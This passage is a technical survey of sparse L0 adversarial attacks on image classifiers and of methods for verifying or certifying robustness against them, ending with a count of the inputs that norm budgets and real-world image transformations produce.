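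Zhong and Liu trace much of the problem to PGD. The obvious L0 version of PGD takes a gradient step on all pixels, then keeps the k largest changes and undoes the rest. This attack tends to get stuck on a poor choice of pixels. For example, it may have already changed one pixel by 0.5. A different pixel might do more damage, but after one small step its change is only 0.04, so the attack undoes it before it can grow.

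The paper's own attack, Sparse-PGD, decides which pixels to change separately from how much to change them. It writes the perturbation as p × m, where p holds a proposed change for every pixel and m is a mask with a 1 at each pixel that changes and a 0 elsewhere.

- The proposed changes only have to respect the pixel range, which is a box. Sparse-PGD therefore updates them by the signs of the gradient, as PGD does under L-infinity.
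- For the mask, the attack keeps an importance score for every pixel and moves these scores along the gradient. It then puts a 1 at the k pixels with the highest scores.
- Small movements in the scores often leave the mask the same. If the attack hasn't succeeded and the mask stays the same for three steps in a row, the attack draws new random scores.

If an attack updates only the selected pixels, its proposed changes at all other pixels become outdated. Zhong and Liu therefore run two versions of Sparse-PGD, one that updates every pixel and one that updates only the selected pixels. They combine Sparse-PGD with a black-box attack, which doesn't use the network's internals, to form Sparse-AutoAttack.

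### Robust accuracy under sparse attacks

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) used Sparse-AutoAttack to test networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels, about 2% of the image. They trained every network in the table on images altered by Sparse-PGD. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. For the "smoothed" rows, they also softened the training labels and added random noise. For Sparse-PGD, the table gives the result of the more damaging version.

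| Training | Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 20 | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| TRADES | 20 | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| TRADES, smoothed | 20 | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| TRADES, smoothed | 1 | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% | 50 min |

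The highest robust accuracy in these tests is 65.5%. In the first row, a tester who ran only Sparse-PGD would report a robust accuracy of 75.3%, more than twice the true upper limit of 36.2%. The network had trained against Sparse-PGD and learned to resist it, but Sparse-RS, which uses random search, still found adversarial examples for most images. In every row, Sparse-RS alone brings robust accuracy to within 2.4 points of the full ensemble.

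The one-step result in the last row was hard to obtain. Plain adversarial training with a single attack step gave a robust accuracy of 0.0%. In one such run, the one-step attack raised the network's accuracy from 77.5% on clean images to 90.4% on altered ones. This is catastrophic overfitting, which Maini and colleagues also encountered in L1 training.

To find the cause, Zhong and colleagues scaled the one-step perturbations down by different factors. If the changes had only been too large, some scaled version should have fooled the network, as happens under L-infinity and L2. None did, and accuracy never fell below 69%. The one-step perturbations also differed from Sparse-AutoAttack's in many pixels. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the one-step attack was choosing the wrong pixels.

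They also found that the training loss under L0 attacks jumps sharply when the network's weights change slightly, even with a budget of one pixel. Such a change can make a completely different set of pixels the best to attack. Softer labels, which replace "100% cat" with a spread of probabilities, reduce these jumps. Combining softer labels with the added noise raised the robust accuracy of one-step TRADES from 31.0% to 63.0%.

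### A ball made of flat pieces

A verifier has to cover every choice of k pixels. For any one choice, the allowed inputs form a k-dimensional box, which any L-infinity verifier can handle. The L0 ball is the union of these boxes, one for each way of choosing k pixels out of n. For example, an image with three pixels and a budget of two gives three squares that meet at the original image.

The number of choices grows quickly. For a 28 by 28 MNIST image, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, give these counts:

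| Budget k | Sets of k pixels |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

A verifier that checked a million sets per second would take 28 days to check one image at k = 5. The CIFAR-10 budget of 20 pixels gives about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets.

A verifier could save work by checking one simple shape that encloses all the flat pieces, but that shape can't be a box. Any pixel might be the one that changes, so even the smallest box that contains the pieces has to span the full pixel range on every side. It therefore contains every possible image, and no useful network gives all of them the same label.

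The L1, L2 and L-infinity balls don't have this difficulty because they are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the ball stays inside it. The L0 ball isn't convex. With a budget of one, an attacker may turn either the first or the second pixel white, but the image halfway between those two has both pixels partly changed, which the budget forbids. Bound propagation works with convex sets, so it seemed certain to include many images that the attacker cannot use.

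### The convex hull and the top-k bound

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) derives the convex hull of the L0 ball, which is the smallest convex set that contains the ball. The paper measures each pixel's change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. The share is 0 if the pixel keeps its value and 1 if it reaches the end of its range. A pixel that drops from 0.8 to 0.4 has covered half the distance to 0, so its share is 0.5. A colour pixel's share is the largest of the shares of its three colour values. The convex hull is the set of all valid images whose shares add up to at most k, the maximum number of pixels that may change.

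Without the limit on pixel values, the condition on the shares describes a stretched L1 diamond. The hull is the part of this diamond inside the pixel box.

The hull of the L0 budget differs from the L1 budget because of the stretching, although researchers often describe them as the same, as Zhong and colleagues do. Take an image of two grey pixels, both at 0.5, and an L0 budget of one pixel. The hull is a diamond that fills half of the square of valid images. An ordinary L1 ball of radius 1 covers the whole square, so a verifier that used it would have to prove the property over twice the area.

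The hull matters because a verifier based on linear bounds uses only the lowest and highest values of linear functions of the input, and these are the same over the hull as over the L0 ball. Every point in the hull is an average of points in the ball, and a linear function's value at an average can't be lower than its lowest value at the points averaged, or higher than its highest. Any remaining looseness comes from the linear treatment of the ReLUs, not from replacing the ball with its hull.

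The minimum is also easy to compute. For each pixel, the verifier finds the largest drop in the function that changing this pixel alone could cause. The minimum is

value at the original image − the sum of the k largest drops.

Earlier work by Chiang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues used this top-k bound for greyscale images with values from 0 to 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to colour images and any pixel range.

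They compare it with two alternatives on a small network with three inputs, of which at most two may change. The function for the first neuron is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃, and its value at the original input is 3.95. Changing x₁, x₂ or x₃ alone can lower that value by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively.

| Set of inputs | Amount subtracted | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pixel box | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12 |
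| Stretched diamond, not cut by the box | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |
| L0 ball or its convex hull | 11.55 + 3 | −10.6 |

The goal was to prove that the network's output is never negative. The top-k bound proved this by giving a lower limit of 0.05 on the output. The box gave a lower limit of −1, which is too low for a proof, and the diamond also failed.

### Equal volumes, different bounds

The diamond's poor result is surprising because its volume is almost the same as the hull's. With 20 pixels and a budget of two, the parts that stick out of the pixel box make up about 0.002% of the diamond's volume. With 784 pixels and a budget of five, they make up less than one part in 10⁷⁰.

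Those parts are thin spikes. The diamond allows a single pixel to use the whole budget, so with k = 5 one pixel can move five times as far as its range permits. The spikes contain almost no volume, but they affect the bound because a linear function over the diamond reaches its minimum at a corner, and the corners are the tips of the spikes. With the diamond, the verifier therefore subtracts k times the largest drop from any single pixel, rather than the drops of k different pixels as it would with the hull.

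Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen saw the same effect in real networks. They let up to 200 pixels vary and counted how often each method proved robustness. For budgets above four, even the whole pixel box proved robustness more often than the diamond, although the box has a far larger volume. A linear bound depends on how far a set extends in the direction that lowers the margin, which volume does not reliably indicate.

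The top-k bound is still too loose to verify most networks in one go. Even with a budget of one pixel, it proved nothing on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks:

| Dataset and network | Correctly labelled, of 100 | Robust to any one-pixel change | Proved by the top-k bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 0 |
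| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMed | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 70 | 61 | 0 |

The figures in the column of robust images are exact because they come from a complete verifier. On the CIFAR-10 network, changing one pixel can change the label of only 9 of the 70 correctly labelled images. This is a much lower share than the 68% that Su and colleagues reported for one-pixel attacks on the same dataset, but the networks differ, and the one here is small and was trained with PGD.

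### Covering designs

A single bound rarely succeeds, and there are too many sets of k pixels to check separately, so complete verifiers check larger blocks of pixels. A proof that a network keeps its label however the pixels in a block of 30 change also covers all 142,506 sets of five pixels within that block. The verifier needs a collection of blocks, called a covering design, such that every set of k pixels lies within at least one block.

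Take an image with seven pixels and a budget of two. There are 21 pairs of pixels, but these seven blocks cover them all:

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}.

Pixels 4 and 7, for example, appear together in the fourth block. Using blocks reduces the number of proofs from 21 to seven. Larger blocks need fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail because more pixels vary at once.

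Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, was the first verifier to use this idea for L0. It first tests 400 random blocks of each size up to 99 pixels to estimate how often a proof succeeds and how long it takes. It uses these estimates to compute the sequence of block sizes that should finish soonest. It then sends each block to GPUPoly, a bound propagation program that runs on a graphics processor. If a proof fails, Calzone covers that block with smaller blocks and tries again. If the proof fails for a block of only k pixels, Calzone passes the block to an exact solver.

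Calzone's weak point was its initial covering. Nobody knows the smallest possible covering for most combinations of image size, block size and budget. Calzone's coverings were on average 4 times as large as the best known lower limit for k = 4, and 8.4 times as large for k = 5. At k = 5, Calzone often hit its five-hour time limit.

Shapira and colleagues addressed this with CoVerD. Finite geometry supplies very small coverings, such as the seven blocks above (the best-known example), but only for certain numbers of pixels, and 784 isn't one of them. CoVerD takes a covering for a larger number of points and deletes the points it doesn't need. If the image has only pixels 1 to 4, deleting 5, 6 and 7 from the blocks above leaves four blocks that cover all six pairs: {1,2,4}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {1,3}. It also leaves three single-pixel blocks, which the verifier can ignore because they contain no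 pair.

The remaining blocks vary in size, but a simple formula gives their average size, so CoVerD can compare many coverings without building them. In one case it started from a covering of 1,508,598 points with blocks of 88,741 points each, and the deletions left blocks of about 46 pixels on average. The full covering would have taken 124 GB of memory, so CoVerD generates the blocks one at a time. CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone on robust images at k = 4 and 5.1 times as fast at k = 5, and it verified some images at k = 6 within 42 minutes.

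Both programs let every pixel in a block vary at once, which is more than the attacker can do. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced GPUPoly's box bounds with their top-k bound, which lets at most k pixels in a block change at once. Proofs then succeed on larger blocks, so fewer blocks are needed. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes. The tests used eight GPUs and allowed five hours per image.

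### FocusBranch

In these verifiers, each block has to contain all the pixels that the attacker changes. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier of the same name that drops this requirement. Each subproblem has a focus set of pixels and a level, which is the number of changed pixels that must lie in the focus set if the attacker uses the whole budget. The other changed pixels can be anywhere in the image.

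Suppose an image has eight pixels, the budget is four, the focus set is {1,3,7,8} and the level is 2. At most two changed pixels may lie outside the focus set. The subproblem includes changing pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 together, because only 5 and 6 lie outside. It excludes changing 2, 4, 5 and 7 together, because 2, 4 and 5 lie outside.

FocusBranch adapts the top-k bound to this rule. Say the four pixels with the largest drops are 2, 4, 5 and 6, and none of them is in the focus set. The ordinary bound would subtract all four drops. FocusBranch instead subtracts the two largest drops inside the focus set, say those of pixels 1 and 7, and then the two largest among the remaining pixels, those of 2 and 4. This total is smaller, so the lower limit on the margin is higher.

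If the bound doesn't prove a subproblem, FocusBranch splits it in one of two ways:

- A focus set with more pixels than the level requires gives way to smaller sets from a covering design. At level 2, {1,3,7,8} splits into {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8}, which together contain every pair. Deng and colleagues call this super branching.
- A focus set with exactly as many pixels as the level requires gains one pixel, and the level rises by one. At level 2, {1,3} splits into six subproblems at level 3, one for each other pixel in the image. This is concrete branching.

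If the focus set at level k has exactly k pixels, no split is possible, so an exact solver searches for an adversarial example that changes only those pixels. This makes FocusBranch complete, as long as the solver is correct and has enough time.

Starting at a low level can save a lot of work. For an MNIST image with k = 5, one proof at level 2, with a focus set of two pixels, covers all of the roughly 79 million five-pixel sets that include both. If the bound succeeds for all 306,936 pairs of pixels, it covers all 2.4 × 10¹² five-pixel sets. But three of the five changed pixels are still unrestricted, so the bound may be too loose. FocusBranch therefore tests a sample of subproblems at every level and starts from the level predicted to take the least time.

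Deng and colleagues compared it with CoVerD, both in its original form and with the top-k bound. Each tool had 30 minutes per image. At k = 5, the tools verified these shares of the candidate images:

| Networks | Candidates | FocusBranch | CoVerD with top-k bound | CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 421 | 87.2% | 42.5% | 0.2% |
| Convolutional | 319 | 85.9% | 61.4% | 31.0% |

Five of the six fully connected networks were trained to be provably robust under L0. On the sixth, FocusBranch verified 69.1% of the candidates, while CoVerD with the top-k bound verified 13.2%. On the convolutional networks, FocusBranch starts below level k less often, so its gain there comes more from processing many subproblems at once on the graphics processor, which CoVerD cannot do. The time limit may also have lowered CoVerD's results, since its developers had allowed it five hours.

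The candidates are also a favourable selection. Deng and colleagues first ran an attack called σ-zero and removed every image with a known adversarial example within the budget. Counting all the images they started with gives a certified accuracy, averaged over the networks:

| Budget k | Candidates | Share of candidates verified | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 99.8% | 85% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% | 76% |
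| 5 | 740 | 86.6% | 58% |
| 6 | 646 | 56.8% | 33% |

These are small problems. Almost all of the images come from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and most of the networks have between 384 and 4,504 neurons. The largest has 34,688. Deng and colleagues tested it and their only CIFAR-10 network on 10 images each, with a budget of three pixels. FocusBranch verified four of the five candidates on the CIFAR-10 network. Zhong and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 20 pixels, and no complete L0 verifier can handle a budget close to that.

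### Certificates from random ablation

Randomized smoothing can certify larger networks under L0 if it hides pixels instead of adding noise to them. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep a few randomly chosen pixels of the image, hide the others and run the base classifier on the result. They repeat this many times and return the most common label.

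The method works because an attacker who changes k pixels can affect a vote only if at least one of them is among the pixels kept. If the image has n pixels and each vote keeps r of them, the probability of this is

Δ = 1 − C(n − k, r) / C(n, r),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels from n. The attack can change the share of votes for any label by at most Δ. The top label therefore stays on top if its share is above 0.5 + Δ.

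For MNIST, Levine and Feizi keep 45 of the 784 pixels. An attacker who changes eight pixels can then affect about 38% of the votes, so the top label needs about 88% of the votes to be certified. Even a unanimous vote can't certify robustness to more than 11 changed pixels. Keeping fewer pixels would raise this limit, but the base classifier needs enough of the image to recognise the digit. The smoothed classifier is about 97% accurate with 45 pixels and about 32% accurate with 5.

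The base classifier must also distinguish hidden pixels from black ones. Levine and Feizi give it two numbers for each greyscale pixel, the value s and its complement 1 − s. Black is (0, 1), white is (1, 0), and a hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no real shade produces.

With 45 pixels kept, the median certificate on MNIST is 8 pixels, meaning that for at least half of the test images, the predicted label is correct and changing up to 8 pixels cannot alter it. On ImageNet, where the images and networks are far too large for CoVerD or FocusBranch, the median is 16 pixels. However, this is a weaker kind of guarantee than theirs because, as with Gaussian smoothing, it holds only with a stated probability and only for the smoothed classifier.

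Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a slightly refined version of this certificate is the best possible for the top label without assumptions about the base classifier. They also extended it to cases where the correct label need only stay among the few most common ones. On ImageNet, with five pixels changed, they certified that the correct label stays in the top three for 69.2% of test images, compared with 9.0% from converting an L2 certificate into an L0 one.

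The certificates may still understate how robust these classifiers are. When Levine and Feizi attacked their smoothed MNIST classifier, the attacks had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, almost four times the certified 8.

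## Counting the inputs to check: norm budgets and real-world transformations

Pei and colleagues write that the search space of adversarial perturbations is "significantly larger" than that of real-world transformations such as rotation or a change of brightness. This can be checked by counting, because image files store whole numbers, so a norm ball and the set of images that a rotation can produce are both finite.

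### Images in a norm ball

For CIFAR-10, the usual L-infinity budget lets each of the 3,072 colour values change by up to 8 steps of 1/255. The usual L2 budget is a straight-line distance of 127.5 steps, and the usual L1 budget is 3,060 steps in total. The L0 row below allows changes to 10 pixels. The counts are calculated from these budgets, not taken from Pei and colleagues, and they ignore the limits on colour values at 0 and 255. C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n.

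| Budget | Formula | Images |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 17³⁰⁷² | about 10³⁷⁸⁰ |
| L2, 0.5 | π¹⁵³⁶ × 127.5³⁰⁷² / 1536! | about 10³⁰⁰² |
| L1, 12 | sum over j of 2ʲ × C(3072, j) × C(3060, j) | about 10²³⁴⁵ |
| L0, 10 pixels | C(1024, 10) × 256³⁰ | about 10⁹⁶ |

Under L-infinity, each value has 17 options, since it can move up to eight steps in either direction or stay the same. The values move independently, so the numbers of options multiply. The L1 formula adds up the cases in which exactly j values change. There are C(3072, j) ways to pick those values, 2ʲ ways to pick their directions, and C(3060, j) ways to divide at most 3,060 steps among them.

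The L2 formula estimates the count as the volume of a ball in 3,072 dimensions. It works because this ball contains almost exactly one whole-number image per unit of volume. For L1, the volume is too small by a factor of about 10⁹⁴, because the budget averages only one step per value and the grid of whole numbers is too coarse at that scale.

Under L0, there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten pixels, and each chosen pixel can take any of 256³ colours. If the budget counted individual colour values instead of pixels, k = 10 would allow only about 2 × 10⁵² images.

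The limits at 0 and 255 lower the first three counts. In the extreme case, an image contains only 0s and 255s, so each value can move in only one direction and the L-infinity ball contains 9³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²⁹³¹. The L0 count already reflects the limits.

The order of the rows depends on the usual budgets as well as on the norms. With a budget of 3/255, the L-infinity ball would contain about 10²⁵⁹⁶ images, fewer than the L2 ball in the table.

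Pei and colleagues worked mostly with larger images. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows 9¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ versions of it, or about 10¹⁴³⁶⁴⁰.

### Critical parameter values

A rotation has only one parameter, the angle, but there are infinitely many angles between −2 and 2 degrees. VeriVis, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, can still cover all of them, because the rotated image has to fit on a grid of pixels. After a very small extra turn, every pixel still rounds to the same position, so the image stays the same.

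Pei and colleagues define critical parameter values as an increasing list c₁ < c₂ < … < cₘ such that any parameter between two neighbours on the list gives the same image as one of those neighbours. A program that tests every value on the list therefore tests every image the transformation can produce.

In the simplest case, brightness, VeriVis adds the same number to every pixel. Only whole numbers matter, so the 511 values from −255 to 255 cover every possible change. For translation, VeriVis checks whole-pixel shifts. Contrast multiplies every pixel value by a gain. Each pair of old and new values gives one ratio, so VeriVis needs at most 256 × 256 gains.

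For an arbitrary transformation, VeriVis builds the list as follows:

1. It takes one pixel and finds every position that the pixel can reach within the allowed parameter range.
2. For each position, it works backwards to a parameter value that sends the pixel there.
3. It does the same for every value that the pixel can take.
4. It discards results outside the allowed range, repeats the process for all other pixels, and sorts the combined list.

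The second step can miss images. Pei and colleagues assume that when many parameter values give the same outcome for a pixel, the program picks one at random. Suppose pixel A moves at 1 degree and pixel B at 1.5 degrees. Any angle between those gives an image in which only A has moved. If the program picks 0.3 and 1.8 degrees for A, and 0.6 and 1.7 for B, it never tests that image, because no pick falls between 1 and 1.5. For rotation, Pei and colleagues instead compute the angles at which pixels switch position, which comes much closer to a complete list of the possible images.

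### Rotating a 3 by 3 image

In a 3 by 3 image centred at (0, 0), the pixel coordinates run from −1 to 1. Rotating the pixel at (1, 0) by an angle c moves it to (cos c, sin c), and the program rounds both coordinates to the nearest integer. The pixel stays at (1, 0) until its vertical coordinate reaches 0.5 at 30 degrees. Its exact position is then (√3/2, 1/2), which rounds to (1, 1). At 60 degrees its horizontal coordinate drops below 0.5 and it moves to (0, 1). Over a full turn it switches position at 30, 60, 120, 150, 210, 240, 300 and 330 degrees, visiting seven new positions and returning to its starting point at the eighth switch.

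The corner pixel at (1, 1) is farther from the centre, at a distance of √2, and it switches at 24.3 and 65.7 degrees in the first quarter-turn. The other edge pixels switch at the same angles as (1, 0), and the other corners at the same angles as (1, 1), because a quarter-turn maps each group onto itself. The centre pixel never moves. This gives the following stages:

| Angle | Edge pixel (1, 0) goes to | Corner pixel (1, 1) goes to |
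|---|---|---|
| 0° to 24.3° | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 24.3° to 30° | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 30° to 60° | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 60° to 65.7° | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 65.7° to 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

A full turn has 16 switch angles, four per quarter, with 16 different arrangements of the pixels between them.

To find a switch angle, VeriVis computes the angle between a pixel's original position (i, j) and the point (i′, j′) where its path crosses a rounding line:

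c = arccos[(ii′ + jj′) / (√(i² + j²) × √(i′² + j′²))].

With (1, 0) and (√3/2, 1/2), this gives 30 degrees. Both published versions of the paper by Pei and colleagues have ij + i′j′ in the numerator. That would give 64.3 degrees, so it is presumably a misprint.

When the image is rotated by between 24.3 and 30 degrees, the corner pixel (1, 1) and the edge pixel (0, 1) both land on (0, 1), and nothing lands on (1, 1). Image software usually avoids such holes by working backwards, finding the original pixel that belongs at each position in the new image. In *Combinatorial structure of rigid transformations in 2D digital images* (2013), Ngo, Kenmochi and colleagues point out that the two procedures can give different images, but their counting results hold for both.

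Researchers in discrete geometry had already studied these switch angles under the name "hinge angles". Thibault, Kenmochi and Sugimoto (2008) state in *Computing admissible rotation angles* that all angles between two consecutive hinge angles give the same digital image, and VeriVis relies on this property.

The image at a hinge angle can differ from the images just before and just after it. If halves always round up, then at exactly 30 degrees the pixel at (1, 0) has already switched, but the pixel at (−1, 0) has not, because −0.5 rounds up to 0. Nouvel and Rémila note in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations* that there are therefore twice as many rotated arrangements as hinge angles. A program that tested only the exact hinge angles could miss all the images in between. Also testing one angle inside each gap avoids this.

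Rounding errors can also put a computed hinge angle on the wrong side of a switch. Nouvel and Rémila show that at least one of the sine and cosine of a hinge angle is always irrational, so the two can't both be stored exactly as decimals. Their algorithm represents each hinge angle with three integers and compares hinge angles using only integer arithmetic.

### How fast the lists grow

Pei and colleagues give an upper limit on the growth of each list, where n is the number of pixels. O(n²), for example, means that the list grows at most in proportion to the square of n, and O(1) means that it doesn't depend on the image size. They also give the largest list for each parameter range they tested:

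| Transformation | Range | Stated growth | 224 × 224 | 299 × 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | three directions | O(1) | 3 | 3 |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | O(1) | 200 | 200 |
| Contrast | gain of 0.5 to 2 | O(1) | 32,512 | 32,512 |
| Translation | −10 to 10 pixels | O(n) | 400 | 400 |
| Covering a patch | any position | O(n) | 33,856 | 67,081 |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | O(n²) | 95,496 | 225,552 |
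| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 | O(n²) | 244,036 | 788,544 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | O(n³) | 250,000 | 810,000 |

The translation count is the same for both image sizes because the range is fixed at 10 pixels. It would grow with n if the shift could be as large as the image. The count of 400 is slightly low, since 21 whole-number shifts along each axis give 441 combinations. Similarly, there are 201 whole numbers from −100 to 100, not 200. A program that leaves out one end of each range would produce both published figures.

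The rotation figures conflict with the paper's introduction, which gives 95,496 angles for a 299 by 299 image. The table assigns that number to 224 by 224 images and gives 225,552 for 299 by 299 images, and geometry supports the table.

For rotation, the list grows like n^1.5, where n is the number of pixels. Pei and colleagues derive a larger bound, O(n²), by letting each pixel reach any of the n positions, but a rotating pixel stays on a circle. A circle of radius r crosses about 2r vertical and 2r horizontal rounding lines, each twice, which makes about 8r switches in a full turn. (The pixel at (1, 0) has r = 1 and eight switches.) The radius is at most about 0.7 times the side of the image, which is √n, so the switches for all n pixels grow like n × √n, or n^1.5.

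A similar argument predicts the size of the list for a small range of angles. A turn of θ radians moves a pixel at (x, y) sideways by about |y|θ and up or down by about |x|θ, so it crosses about (|x| + |y|)θ rounding lines. In a square image of side w, the average of |x| + |y| is w/2. There are w² pixels, and groups of four share their switch angles, so the number of different angles is about

w² × (w/2) × θ / 4 = θw³/8.

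A range of 4 degrees is 0.0698 radians, which gives:

| Side of the image | θw³/8 | Count by Pei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,727 | 8,370 |
| 224 | 98,082 | 95,496 |
| 299 | 233,271 | 225,552 |

The formula is 3 to 4% too high. Some overestimate is expected because additional pixels share hinge angles, such as those at (1, 2) and (3, 6), as Nouvel and Rémila show. The count by Pei and colleagues grows by a factor of 2.36 when the image side increases from 224 to 299 pixels. Growth proportional to n^1.5, where n is the number of pixels, would give a factor of 2.38, and growth proportional to n² would give 3.17.

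Published mathematical bounds are consistent with this. Nouvel and Rémila give an upper bound of 8m³ hinge angles for an image of radius m, and Ngo and colleagues list O(N³) rotations for an image of side N, or n^1.5 for n = N² pixels. In *Two-dimensional pattern matching with rotations*, Amir, Butman and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the number of different rotations of a pattern, which they needed to search a large image for a small one at every angle.

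The limit for shear is also too generous. A horizontal shear c moves a pixel in column i and row j to i + jc. Because i is a whole number, the rounded position changes only when jc passes 0.5, 1.5 and so on. If c can rise to 0.01 and the rows are numbered from 1 to 224, rows 50 to 149 switch once and rows 150 to 224 switch twice, for a total of 250 switches. Negative shears add another 250. The 500 horizontal and 500 vertical values give 250,000 combinations, which matches the table. For a side of 299, the same method gives 900 × 900 = 810,000, which also matches. The number of values per direction grows like n, so the number of pairs grows like n², not n³.

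The 500 values include repeats. For example, row 50 switches at 0.5/50 = 0.01, and row 150 switches for the second time at 1.5/150 = 0.01. Without the repeats there are 450 values per direction, or 202,500 pairs. The choice of origin affects the count even more. If the software sheared the image around its centre instead of a corner, no row would be more than 112 rows from the origin, and only about 16,000 pairs would remain.

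### What interpolation changes

All these position counts assume that the software copies the nearest pixel. Many programs instead use bilinear interpolation, which *TSS* (2020), a paper on certifying robustness to image transformations, defines as a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Pixels closer to the sampled point get more weight.

In the 3 by 3 image, sampling the point 10 degrees around the circle from (1, 0) with nearest-pixel rounding still returns the value at (1, 0). With interpolation, that pixel gets 81.4% of the weight, the corner (1, 1) gets 17.1%, and two other pixels share the rest. If the pixel at (1, 0) has the value 200 and the others have 100, the interpolated value is about 181 at 10 degrees and about 179 at 11 degrees.

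If the network receives these averages without rounding, the image changes continuously with the angle and no finite list covers every case. If the software rounds the averages to whole numbers, the list is finite again, but its length depends on the picture. A uniformly grey image gives very few different results, apart from its borders, while a picture full of sharp edges gives many.

The same geometry gives a rough upper limit for a 224 by 224 photo. Over a range of 4 degrees, the sampled points cross about 392,000 grid lines in total. Between two lines, each of the three colour values can pass through up to 255 levels, so the list could have around 300 million entries, about 3,000 times as many as with nearest-pixel rounding. The real number would be much smaller for most photos because their neighbouring pixels have similar values.

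VeriVis uses OpenCV, an image-processing library that offers both nearest-pixel rounding and interpolation. Checking a list of images built with nearest-pixel rounding guarantees nothing about images rotated with interpolation, so the list and the rotated images have to use the same method.

Later verifiers mostly assume interpolation and do not enumerate the inputs. One of them, *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), notes that a pixel's value is a nonsmooth function of the angle, with possible kinks where the sampled point moves from one group of four pixels to the next. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) calls computing the exact set of transformed images intractable and encloses the set between bounds instead.

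### Combined transformations

A photo taken from a moving car may be rotated, shifted and darker at the same time. For such cases, VeriVis tests every combination of the separate lists, so the counts multiply. For a 224 by 224 image:

| Combination | Images |
|---|---|
| Rotation and brightness | 1.9 × 10⁷ |
| The same with translation | 7.6 × 10⁹ |
| The same with contrast | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| The same with scaling and shear | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

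The count in each row is an upper limit, since different combinations may produce the same image. At a thousand images per second, checking the first row would take about five hours and the second about three months. The last row has far too many images to check exhaustively, though still far fewer than the L-infinity ball.

Multiplying the lists also leaves out some images, because VeriVis rounds after each transformation, while a camera that turns and moves at the same time produces an image that is rounded only once. Ngo and colleagues describe the same problem with an older way of rotating images, which splits the rotation into three shears and doesn't always give the same result as a rotation done in one step.

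The difference also affects the count. The list of rotations grows like n^1.5 and the list of whole-pixel shifts like n, so the number of pairs grows like n^2.5. Ngo and colleagues show that combining a rotation with an arbitrary shift in one step gives up to O(N⁹) different results, or n^4.5. Many of these come from shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which change how the rotated pixels round. They also list O(N¹⁸) for affine transformations, which combine rotation, scaling, shear and translation, and O(N²⁴) for projective ones, which add changes of perspective.

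### Exceptions to the claim

Pei and colleagues are right about the usual budgets. Even the smallest count for CIFAR-10, 10⁹⁶ for changing ten pixels, is far larger than the count for any single transformation or for the combinations above. The difference comes from the number of independent choices. A brightness change of at most 8 steps produces 17 images, because every pixel changes by the same amount. If each of the 3,072 values can change independently by up to 8 steps, there are 17³⁰⁷² images.

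The claim fails for small L0 budgets. For a fixed k, the number of images grows like nᵏ, which is polynomial in n, as are the sizes of the lists for real-world transformations. In a 28 by 28 greyscale image, an attacker who changes one pixel can produce 784 × 255 = 199,920 new images. That is slightly fewer than the 202,500 shears that remain when repeats are removed from the 250,000 in the table.

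However, this comparison uses images of different sizes. In a 28 by 28 image, a shear of 0.01 moves no pixel by more than 0.28 pixels, so the image is unchanged after rounding. A 224 by 224 greyscale image has 12.8 million possible one-pixel changes, about 50 times the number of shears. But combining rotation and brightness changes gives up to 19.1 million images of that size, so the exception also holds for images of equal size.

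Growth rates give another exception. The number of affine transformations can grow like n⁹, while the number of images within an L0 budget of eight pixels grows only like n⁸. For a large enough image, the affine transformations could therefore outnumber the eight-pixel changes, although the eight-pixel count is far larger for small images because each pixel can take so many values.

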